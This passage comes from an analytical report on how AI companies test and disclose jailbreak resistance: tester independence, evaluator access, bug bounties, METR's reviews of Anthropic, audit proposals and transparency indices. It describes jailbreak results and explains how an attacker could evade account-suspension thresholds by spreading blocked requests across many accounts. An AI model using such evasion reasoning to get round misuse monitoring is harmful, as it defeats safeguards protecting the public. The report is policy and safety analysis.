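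A model's CASI score can change a lot without any change to the model. In the May 2026 ranking, F5 Labs reported that one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had fallen from 91.03 to 73.31. A company can't change weights that people have already downloaded, so F5 most likely changed its attacks or its scoring. The same ranking gave GPT-5.5 a low score of 65.35, although FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model. Both results may be accurate, because a model can give harmful answers to scattered attacks without any one attack working across a whole domain.

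### The testers' commercial ties

Most of these testers have commercial ties to the companies they test, or sell related products. Gray Swan has the closest ties. Anthropic used it to attack Fable 5.1, and OpenAI published Gray Swan's prompt-injection results for Astra. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The change log for Gray Swan's tracker lists results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the firm appears to be grading one of its own products. Gray Swan has published an independence policy. It also keeps models anonymous in its competitions, which protects against bias by the participants but not by the firm.

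The other testers have weaker or less direct ties. FAR.AI also tests models for developers before and after release, and it showed the companies its full report before publication so they could correct errors. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a risk classification it developed with Microsoft and NVIDIA, which both make AI models, and Gray Swan was among the supporters. F5 sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about unsafe models. GAO is the exception because it works for Congress and doesn't depend on AI companies for business.

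The results can still be right despite these ties. Testers who work with developers often understand the safeguards better, and FAR.AI published very unflattering findings about two large companies. The greater risk is that the ties influence choices readers can't see, such as which attacks to include or which models to leave out. The best protection is for a tester without these ties to repeat the work. Claude's and GPT's good results would be more convincing if a body like GAO had produced them.

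### Does fuller disclosure go with stronger safeguards?

The claims seem to have held up in FAR.AI's test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which disclose the most about attacks on their safeguards. It cheaply broke models from Google and xAI, which disclose less. Google had published only a short model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and xAI has relied on compact tables of automated results.

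But four companies are far too few to show whether companies that disclose more have stronger safeguards. Even if disclosure and strength were unrelated, the two most open companies would also be the two strongest one time in six. The sample also can't show which causes which. Publishing may push companies to improve, since weak results are embarrassing. Companies with strong safeguards may also publish more because they have good results to report.

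A third possibility, and the most plausible, is that investment leads to both stronger safeguards and more disclosure. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. A company that pays for such a programme also has more test results to publish.

DeepSeek is a partial counterexample. It was unusually open about jailbreaks of R1, yet Struppek and colleagues jailbroke its later model, V4-Pro, almost every time. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

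Google is a better test because it went from publishing a short card for Gemini 3.1 Pro to a full report on Gemini 4 Argon, while much else about the company stayed the same. Running FAR.AI's original 1,500 candidates against Argon would show whether Google's safeguards improved along with its reporting, but not whether one caused the other.

A larger study could use the 54 models on which Gray Swan has run its chemical and biological jailbreak tests. A researcher could score each model's documents on the six reporting items and compare those scores with the test results. But models from the same company share staff, methods and often safeguards, so 54 models would provide much less evidence than 54 separate companies.

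## What can independent evaluators verify?

Independent evaluators can check few of the claims that matter most about jailbreaks. Anyone can read a model report for gaps and contradictions, and anyone with an account can attack the finished product. Testing individual safeguard layers requires access that only the developer can grant, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind report granting it for no more than three weeks. No outsider can yet confirm that a company has disclosed every serious failure it knows about. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that outside evaluators had begun working inside the company. They soon showed that Anthropic had given readers too little information in one of its public statements, though that statement was about the speed of AI research, not jailbreaks.

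### What it takes to check a claim

The table sorts claims by what an evaluator would need in order to check them.

| What the evaluator needs | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents alone | OpenAI planned to publish a Safeguards Report with each new model | Look for the report. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a summary and kept the full version internal |
| The public product | Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers should always block requests to write ransomware | Send such requests, plain and disguised, from an ordinary account |
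| Special access | OpenAI says Astra without its outer safeguards refused 97.3% of known jailbreak prompts on high-risk biology | Run similar prompts on a version with the outer safeguards off |
| More access than any outsider has today | Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1 | See every finding inside the company and rule out that anything is missing |

Evaluators can use documents to find inconsistencies as well as missing reports, especially when a company has answered the same question in two places. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had released the same version of their latest flagship model that they had tested. Google DeepMind ticked the option for companies that had changed the model and documented every change, but then explained that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro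 after testing and had not mentioned them in the model card. The changes may well have been harmless, but readers of the card could not have known that the results came from a slightly different model. Evaluators can't detect a false claim from documents alone if the company repeats it consistently.

Retesting a company's public product is the strongest check evaluators can run without its permission. The Institute collects scores from public benchmarks, including HarmBench, which tests resistance to jailbreaks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.99 out of 1 on HarmBench, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 0.68. The Institute has no scores for Meta's Muse Spark on any of its four sets of benchmarks.

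Independent evaluators also make mistakes. In the same set of tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on a multiple-choice test of social bias. Random guessing would score much higher, so the scoring program probably failed to parse Gemini's answers. Gemini's published average of 0.87 matches the average of its other four scores, which suggests that it excludes the zero.

Evaluators who retest the public product can't tell which safeguard prevented a harmful answer. SecureBio found weak refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra only because OpenAI let it test the model with the biological classifiers off. Evaluators also need a company's logs to check how much misuse its monitoring catches, and they need the old classifier as well as the new one to check whether the new one is stronger or just blocks more of everything.

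Claims that nothing went wrong are the hardest to check, because the evaluator has to look for problems that may be missing from the records. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security professionals, points out that Anthropic's biological classifiers failed to cover its contractors' traffic for eleven months and that Anthropic itself hadn't noticed earlier. An outsider would have had to know this traffic existed before asking whether the classifiers covered it.

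### The terms companies give external testers

Five companies answered the Institute's survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The table shows what the Institute recorded from the other four companies' answers and model reports. "Not specified" means the Institute found no clear answer.

| Term | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark |
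|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest access | Not specified | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not specified |
| Model version | Pre-release versions | Early versions, final candidates and a helpful-only version | A version without the filters relevant to the tester's subject | A helpful-only version |
| Payment | Not specified | Offered to all testers, though some decline | Paid, whatever the tester concludes | Not specified |
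| Confidentiality | Not specified | Testers need approval to publish pre-release results | Google doesn't keep testers' prompts or the model's answers | Not specified |
| Who decides what is printed | Testers may publish after Anthropic reviews and possibly redacts the text | OpenAI has the final say over its system card | Google has the final say over its card and report | Not specified |

Three weeks is 15 working days, while the EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 for most evaluations. The survey asked for the longest access that any tester received, so others may have had less. Anthropic left the question blank, but a more recent case gives some idea of its practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 working days under an unpaid agreement to assess the model's ability to do AI research (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on what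 Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

The kind of access matters as much as its length. Google's testers had the relevant filters switched off, which is right for measuring what a model can do but prevents them from measuring whether the filters work. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content, and the reasoning of the models that do the monitoring, all of which is much more useful for finding jailbreaks. OpenAI also told the Institute that Gray Swan and FAR.AI had looked for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5. Meta named Scale AI and Handshake AI as firms that tested Muse Spark's resistance to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

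A test can become less useful over time if the company keeps the testers' prompts, because it could train its next model to refuse those exact prompts. The testers would then see an improvement that real attackers wouldn't notice. The EU's code tells companies not to store or analyse the test material without the testers' permission. OpenAI deletes it on request where this is technically feasible. But a company can't fix a jailbreak it hasn't seen, so testers have to share the prompts that worked and keep enough others back for the next round.

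Paying testers is less of a problem when the fee doesn't depend on the result, and both OpenAI and Google say that theirs doesn't. But testers also want to be hired again, and that incentive is harder to remove by contract. OpenAI's list of testers with no financial ties to it included only METR and the British and American government institutes, and none of the private firms that specialise in jailbreaks.

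Control over publication affects readers most. Outsiders may publish tests of OpenAI's released models without its approval, but they need approval to publish anything they learned before release. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only arrangement Google reported is one in which Google writes a high-level summary of the testers' findings. If Google left out a serious jailbreak that a tester had found, readers of the model card couldn't tell. There is no evidence that this has happened. Secrecy also isn't always the company's choice, as OpenAI says the government institutes sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

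### Bug bounties

A bug bounty lets people test a model's safeguards without a contract, and pays them only if they succeed. The Institute compared the companies' terms as of early June 2026.

| Developer | Scope | Highest reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifiers against harmful biological questions, and ordinary security flaws | $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak | Participants may disclose only that the programme exists and that they took part |
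| OpenAI | Biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, from 23 April to 22 June 2026 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all five test questions | Covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Google | Security flaws and abuse in its AI products, including harmful "rogue actions" | $20,000 | Researchers choose when to publish but should warn Google first |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extracting training data | $30,000 | Researchers must give Meta reasonable time to investigate |
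| xAI | Ordinary security flaws only | $20,000 | Researchers keep findings private until xAI closes the case |

The Institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

xAI explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI safety. Someone who found a way to get weapons instructions from Grok would therefore earn nothing, while someone who found a flaw in its login page might earn thousands. This is the wrong way round for a company whose model FAR.AI broke at an estimated cost of $58. Meta's terms also appear to leave out jailbreaks. The Institute's own summary credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but its detailed entry restricts them to privacy and security.

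Anthropic and OpenAI are right to pay testers for finding universal jailbreaks, but the rewards may be too small. Suppose a skilled tester has a one in ten chance of finding one in 200 hours. A $35,000 reward is then worth $3,500 on average, or $17.50 an hour, which few security professionals would accept. OpenAI offered its main prize only to the first person to succeed, which lowers the expected reward further, although OpenAI could pay smaller amounts for partial success.

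Anthropic and OpenAI are right to stop participants from publishing working biological jailbreaks, but their confidentiality terms also stop participants from revealing that one exists. Only the company can say how many people took part, how many succeeded and how quickly it fixed what they found. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether an unclaimed prize means that the safeguards are strong or that hardly anyone tried.

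### Did anyone review the companies' own evaluations?

A tester attacks the model, while a reviewer checks whether the company ran its own tests properly, reported them accurately and drew reasonable conclusions. The Future of Life Institute recorded "Not Mentioned" under independent review of safety evaluations for all nine companies in its July 2026 index, which used evidence up to 3 June.

That entry is too harsh on Anthropic, at least outside the system cards that the Institute was grading. In March, METR published a *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the danger of Claude Opus 4.6 secretly working against the company. METR saw the unredacted report and found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in places. It reviewed a February version and then a March revision, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. In May,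 METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and again expected changes to the public version. Neither review covered jailbreaks, so the Institute's finding still stands on that subject.

In September, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR staff had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company also said it was working with SecureBio and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028.

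### What METR corrected

METR's November 2026 review is the best example so far of what a reviewer with inside access can do, though it examined whether AI is speeding up AI research, not jailbreaks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. At 40 hours a week, their work comes to roughly 1,100 hours, about fifteen times as long as Trajectory Labs spent attacking Fable 5.1.

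In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The number matters because Anthropic had earlier cited the lack of a sustained doubling as one reason Opus 4.7 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

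Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would have drawn the same conclusion from it if the figure had been 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It disagreed about how close the models were to the early warning threshold, which it thought they had plausibly already crossed.

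A reviewer could correct statements about jailbreaks in the same way. Anthropic says only that it knows of no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, but a reviewer with its internal list of known jailbreaks could tell the public how serious the worst one was.

### What the redactions hid

METR could publish its verdict, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR disclosed this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the longer study published with the review. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard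 even to describe.

This is a loss because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's best estimate was a doubling in the rate of progress, but that it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. Outside experts might have interpreted the same data differently, but they can't see it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the assessment led many people to expect rapid AI progress sooner. Those people were relying on METR's judgement and on the part of the evidence Anthropic let it publish.

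A company's formal powers over a review are a poor guide to how much readers will see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under stricter terms than METR had for its November assessment. They saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing. For the November assessment, METR had far more access and better publication rights, but most of the key evidence stayed hidden, probably because the evaluators had seen much more that was worth hiding. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR could state that no hidden information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted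 otherwise.

Anthropic's stated reason for the November redactions would rarely apply to jailbreak results. Knowing that testers got past a classifier 3 times in 200 attempts wouldn't help a competitor train a better model. Anthropic would still have grounds to redact the testers' method.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026). The November assessment shows how these two rules work together.

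The arrangement with Accenture is more relevant to jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists red-teaming and testing safeguards among the firm's tasks. Accenture's evaluators would be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about their release, question staff and report incidents. With that access, they might notice a group of users whose traffic bypasses a classifier. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

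The objection to Accenture is its commercial relationship with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic concedes the point about money, saying that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't yet exist. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture is a large firm with many other clients, so it may formally meet that standard. But it has a good deal to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic, much more than METR, which takes no payment.

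Embedded evaluators may also see the secrets of several competitors. In its survey answers, Meta named Faculty, the Accenture business that will lead the work at Anthropic, as one of the firms that helped with biosecurity testing for Muse Spark. Experience at several companies makes an evaluator better at the job, but it gives each company a reason to restrict what the evaluator sees.

Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. For jailbreaks, repeatable tests are needed more urgently. An evaluator who has read every internal document can offer an informed opinion on the safeguards, but readers can compare two models only if someone has run the same attacks on both.

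### Proposals for graded audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for outside scrutiny. It argues that publishing more can't produce enough trust by itself, because many relevant details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes that independent auditors examine the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions, as accountants do for company finances. Each audit would carry one of four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence to place in it.

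| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for leading developers |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and looks at the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
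| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would make it much clearer how far to trust a statement such as "outside experts tested our safeguards." An AAL-1 auditor of Fable 5.1 might repeat some of the red-teaming and check Anthropic's account of the results. An AAL-2 auditor might also compare the published account with the logs and the internal list of jailbreaks. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out that the company had kept a serious jailbreak off the list, which is why no outsider can fully verify that kind of claim today.

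The plan also suits jailbreak testing well because auditors would choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's, and their conclusions would expire automatically once an important assumption stopped being true. Under the plan, FAR.AI's biology result for Fable 5 would have lapsed when Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier, and readers would have known they needed a new result.

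The main practical obstacle is a shortage of auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for the field to grow quickly without lowering its standards, and propose an accreditation scheme to help. That will be difficult because few people can break a leading model's safeguards, and AI companies want to hire them too. If demand for audits grows faster than the supply of skilled attackers, companies will get audits that only check paperwork. Brundage and colleagues warn against this kind of "checkbox exercise".

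Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit pays them, and companies can shop around for the most agreeable one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of listed companies. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but would also benefit if governments required it.

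Companies can reasonably object that wider access creates new risks. Anyone who learns a working jailbreak might leak it, and a detailed description of the safeguards would help an attacker. The proposal would let a company show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms, so the objection is a reason to control access rather than refuse it. A stronger objection is that a thorough audit could delay a release, or finish after a newer model had replaced the one it covered. The proposed answer is to study slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes decisions, at long intervals and to test fast-changing ones automatically.

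Brundage and colleagues also suggest ways to create demand for audits before laws require them. Governments could ask for an audit when they buy AI services, with stricter rules for health and defence. Governments could also require leading developers to carry explicit insurance against AI-related risks.

The proposal that is easiest to adopt would help people who have no special access. An outsider who checks whether Fable blocks ransomware requests has to send requests that look like a criminal's, and may lose their account as a result. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", which would protect researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. A company could adopt one for its own products without waiting for a law. The hard part is writing conditions that prevent criminals from passing off their requests as research once they are caught.

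## What counts as meaningful transparency?

A disclosure about jailbreaks is meaningful if it lets readers judge how well the safeguards work and tell if the company's conclusion is wrong. None of five prominent schemes for grading AI companies' reporting and safety practices applies that test. Two award points for publishing how well safeguards work, but so few that a company can score highly without them. The main argument against fuller disclosure, that it would help attackers, is a good reason to withhold methods and detection thresholds, but not the hours testers worked, the definition of success or the overall results.

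### STREAM, a standard for capability tests

Some of the most detailed reporting rules cover tests of what a model knows rather than attacks on its safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of a model's abilities in chemistry and biology. The criteria cover the threat the test is meant to assess, the test's design and grading, how testers prompted the model, the model's scores, a baseline such as human experts' scores, and the company's interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

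The criteria are specific. For example, a report must state how many questions the test has and whether anyone compared an automated grader with human graders. McCaslin and colleagues avoided vaguer wording so that a company could comply only by telling readers something useful. They also provide a three-page template and found that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria.

STREAM grades the reporting, not the test, so a company can get full marks for a badly designed test if it describes the test completely. This is reasonable, because readers can spot a bad design only if the company describes it.

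Several of the criteria would also suit jailbreak tests. A report must identify the exact model version, state which safeguards were on, give the uncertainty in the results and mention notable disagreements about what they mean. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that meeting the standard isn't enough for red-teaming. The criteria don't cover how many hours attackers worked, whether they learned from each blocked attempt, or what the company did about the jailbreaks they found, and a company could meet them all without ever having attacked its own safeguards.

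One rule, that information counts only if it appears in the model report itself, would be awkward for Anthropic, which spreads its account of Fable's safeguards across system cards, a risk report and a separate severity scale. The rule saves readers from searching for the evidence, but it also gives companies a reason to repeat material and lengthen reports that are already long. Adding a one-page summary of the attacks to each system card would solve most of the problem.

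### Three reports against the standard

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because these were among the most detailed available. All three predate the standard, so the companies couldn't have followed it.

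Of the 23 criteria that the study counted, 8 were fully met by at least one report, 8 were partly met at best, and 7 were not met by any report. The reporting on each individual test met fewer criteria than the reports did together. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by adopting each other's reporting practices.

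None of the reports gave an example question, fully described how testers had prompted the model, or specified what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission would matter most for jailbreaks, because almost any result can look acceptable if the company decides what it means after testing. When a company says before testing that it will delay a release if anyone finds a universal jailbreak within 200 hours, readers can later check whether it kept its word.

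Missing details can change what a score means. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, but OpenAI used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio ran the harder version it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the newer model was better. Google DeepMind left out human experts' scores for its tests. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

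All three researchers who wrote the study also helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that others might score some criteria differently, though they sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams before finalising them. The results are old, but the method would work for current reports, and someone should extend it to red-teaming.

### Audit cards

Audit cards cover more of what a reader needs to know about a jailbreak test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting any evaluation of an AI system, including red-teaming. The card records who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. It should also justify the testers' choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

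Companies most often leave out what access and resources testers had and how testers were chosen and paid. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information on an item, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. The overall average was 0.86. Reports averaged 1.25 on what the testers had evaluated and 1.15 on how, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how testers were chosen and paid. Of 21 governance frameworks in the study, only two call for reports to disclose the testers' access and resources.

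A good audit card also states when its results stop applying, for example after the company retrains the model. None of the 20 reports did this. The gap is especially serious for jailbreak tests because a company can change its safeguards soon after a test, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier after FAR.AI tested it.

Audit cards describe how testers worked, so to cover jailbreaks they would also need to include the number of successful attacks and what the company did about each one. They also can't prove that what a company wrote is true. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that other fields deal with false reporting through formal scrutiny and sometimes legal action.

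### What the indices score

Transparency indices give each company or model a single score, which is convenient but hides how little of the score concerns safeguards. In the AI Transparency Atlas, jailbreaks, adversarial robustness and red-teaming results together count for 7 points in 100, the same as a description of the training dataset. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models read the public documents and vote on whether each subject was "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". This cost under $3 for 50 models, so anyone could repeat it after every release. However, the labels measure how much a company wrote about a subject, so a company could be rated "detailed" on jailbreaks without disclosing how long anyone had spent looking for them.

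*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover much more than safety, from the energy used in training to protection for whistleblowers. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. One indicator is whether a company discloses the effectiveness of the safeguards it adds after initial training, and another is whether outsiders could reproduce its tests of them. Others cover bug bounties and the company's policy on suing researchers who test its models in good faith.

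No company let outsiders reproduce its safeguard tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM each earned four of the five points for safeguards built into the model, so they must have missed only the one for reproducibility. The three tied here even though IBM's total score was far higher, so the total is a poor guide to how well a company reports on jailbreak testing.

The reproducibility indicator would also be a poor standard for jailbreaks. To earn it, a company must publish the code and prompts it used, and publishing prompts that got past the safeguards would give attackers working jailbreaks. It would make more sense to let an independent body repeat these tests in private.

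The average score fell from 58 in 2024, partly because the test had changed. Only 9 indicators stayed the same, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made some of the others stricter. Companies also cooperated less. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

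The AI Safety Index grades companies on their conduct as well as their openness. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed the evidence on nine companies, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades. The table shows three of those grades next to the share of safeguards points each company earned in the 2025 transparency index.

| Developer | AI Safety Index, overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Points for safeguards, transparency index |
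|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- | 40% (Google) |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | 0% |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D | Not scored |
| Alibaba | D- | F | D | 0% |
| xAI | F | D- | D | 0% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | 20% |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | 20% |

None of the ten indicators behind the "information sharing" grade covers red-teaming results, so it isn't the grade to use for jailbreak reporting. Its indicators include publishing the model's standing instructions, signing voluntary commitments and answering the Institute's own survey. Safeguard testing is covered elsewhere, by indicators on outside testing, bug bounties, safety benchmarks and protection against fine-tuning. The experts choose their own weights, so readers can't tell how much any indicator affected a grade.

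xAI shows how much a score depends on what an index measures. It was among the best companies in the Atlas, with about 80%, but tied for last in the Foundation Model Transparency Index and got an F in the AI Safety Index. The three looked at different models and periods, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The Atlas gives credit for covering subjects in public documents, and xAI's compact cards do cover refusals and attacks.

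### Why length is a poor measure

The system card for Fable 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a review by someone who regularly reads such cards. Even this reviewer skipped parts because of the length. A company can disclose an important weakness deep in a document this long and still be fairly sure that few customers will notice it.

The extra pages in a longer report are often about something other than safeguard testing. Under 2% of Anthropic's September card covers attacks on the cyber safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has about seven times as many pages on dangerous capabilities as on how well the safeguards withstand attack. The lengths of the two reports therefore don't show which company tested its safeguards harder.

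Long documents also make errors harder to find. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had read "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The wrong name could mislead a reader about which protections were on. Anthropic listed the corrections at the front of the card, which is good practice.

Transparency is better measured by how many of the six reporting items a reader can find and understand in ten minutes than by a report's length. A long report helps specialists, who need the details to check a company's reasoning, but it still needs a short summary that states who attacked the model, for how long, and what they achieved.

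### The case for withholding

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. Publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous because anyone can copy it and the company can't take it back. It may also work on other companies' models, as FAR.AI's shared set of jailbreaks did on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a company described a successful attack on its own model, it might fix the problem in a week, but weaker models might stay exposed for months.

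Some numbers help attackers too. Suppose a company suspends any account that has five weapons requests blocked in a day. An attacker who knew this could stop at four and continue the next day. With 100 accounts, the attacker could have 400 requests a day blocked without losing any of them. If the limit is secret, attackers have to guess it, and they lose an account each time they guess too high.

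Detailed success rates can show an attacker where to start. If a classifier catches 99% of requests about one pathogen and 80% of those about another, an attacker willing to use either would choose the second. The time a company takes to fix a jailbreak is also useful to attackers, because it indicates how long a new method is likely to last.

Facts that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. One document might describe the order of the safeguards, another the error rate of each, and a third the subjects on which the company has the least data. An attacker could combine them into a plan that none of the documents contains. Because an attacker needs only one method that works, the harm from a small leak can outweigh the benefit of a large amount of public reassurance.

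McCaslin and colleagues take such dangers seriously, including the danger of drawing attention to a weakness. When other attackers hear that someone has found a jailbreak, they learn that the search can succeed, even if they don't learn how.

### What companies can publish safely

There are strong arguments for withholding methods and thresholds, but much weaker ones for withholding the facts readers most need, such as how often attacks succeed. Attackers can already estimate that rate by attacking the model, and Gray Swan publishes such rates for many models. A company that withholds its own figure mainly keeps it from customers, journalists and smaller governments, who don't want to run attacks themselves.

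Companies can also publish numbers in a form that is less useful to attackers but still informs everyone else. They can give one rate for all of biology rather than one for each pathogen. They can report how they handled a jailbreak only after fixing it, as software companies often do with security flaws. They can give the typical fix time for a six-month period, which reveals less than the exact time for each case but still shows whether the company responds in days or months.

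Disclosing how much effort testers spent and what they counted as success tells attackers very little. Reporting that skilled testers needed 300 hours to find a universal jailbreak would discourage more attackers than it would help. Reporting three hours would encourage them, but the company's weak safeguards would be a bigger problem than the disclosure.

Companies can also safely report how often their safeguards block harmless requests by mistake. In its September card, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards make this mistake less often than Fable 5's did at launch, and that they trigger more often than Opus 5's. It could give the percentages without telling anyone how to get past the classifiers. When Fable 5 came back, Poireault reported Anthropic's figure of "over 99%", which gave a rate without revealing a method. Anthropic could have added the number of attempts just as safely.

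Companies should keep account thresholds, such as a limit of five blocked requests, private because readers don't need them to judge how well the system works. A company could show that by reporting what share of planted misuse the system caught.

Details too dangerous to publish can be shared with someone who can judge them. Testers can give the full method to the developer so that it can fix the problem, and to a government institute if other companies' models may have the same weakness. Under STREAM, a company loses no marks for omitting hazardous details if it shares them with an independent party and that party makes a statement about them in the report. Staufer and colleagues see redaction as a simple way to protect sensitive information, and cite the redactions companies make when they first sell shares to the public.

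An independent party's statement is only as good as the access the company gave that party. The party should write the statement itself and say what it saw, whether it repeated any tests and whether the company could edit the text. Anthropic's second-hand account of CAISI's opinion of Fable 5 doesn't meet that standard.

### An invented disclosure

The example below is invented. The company, the model, the institute and all the figures are fictional.

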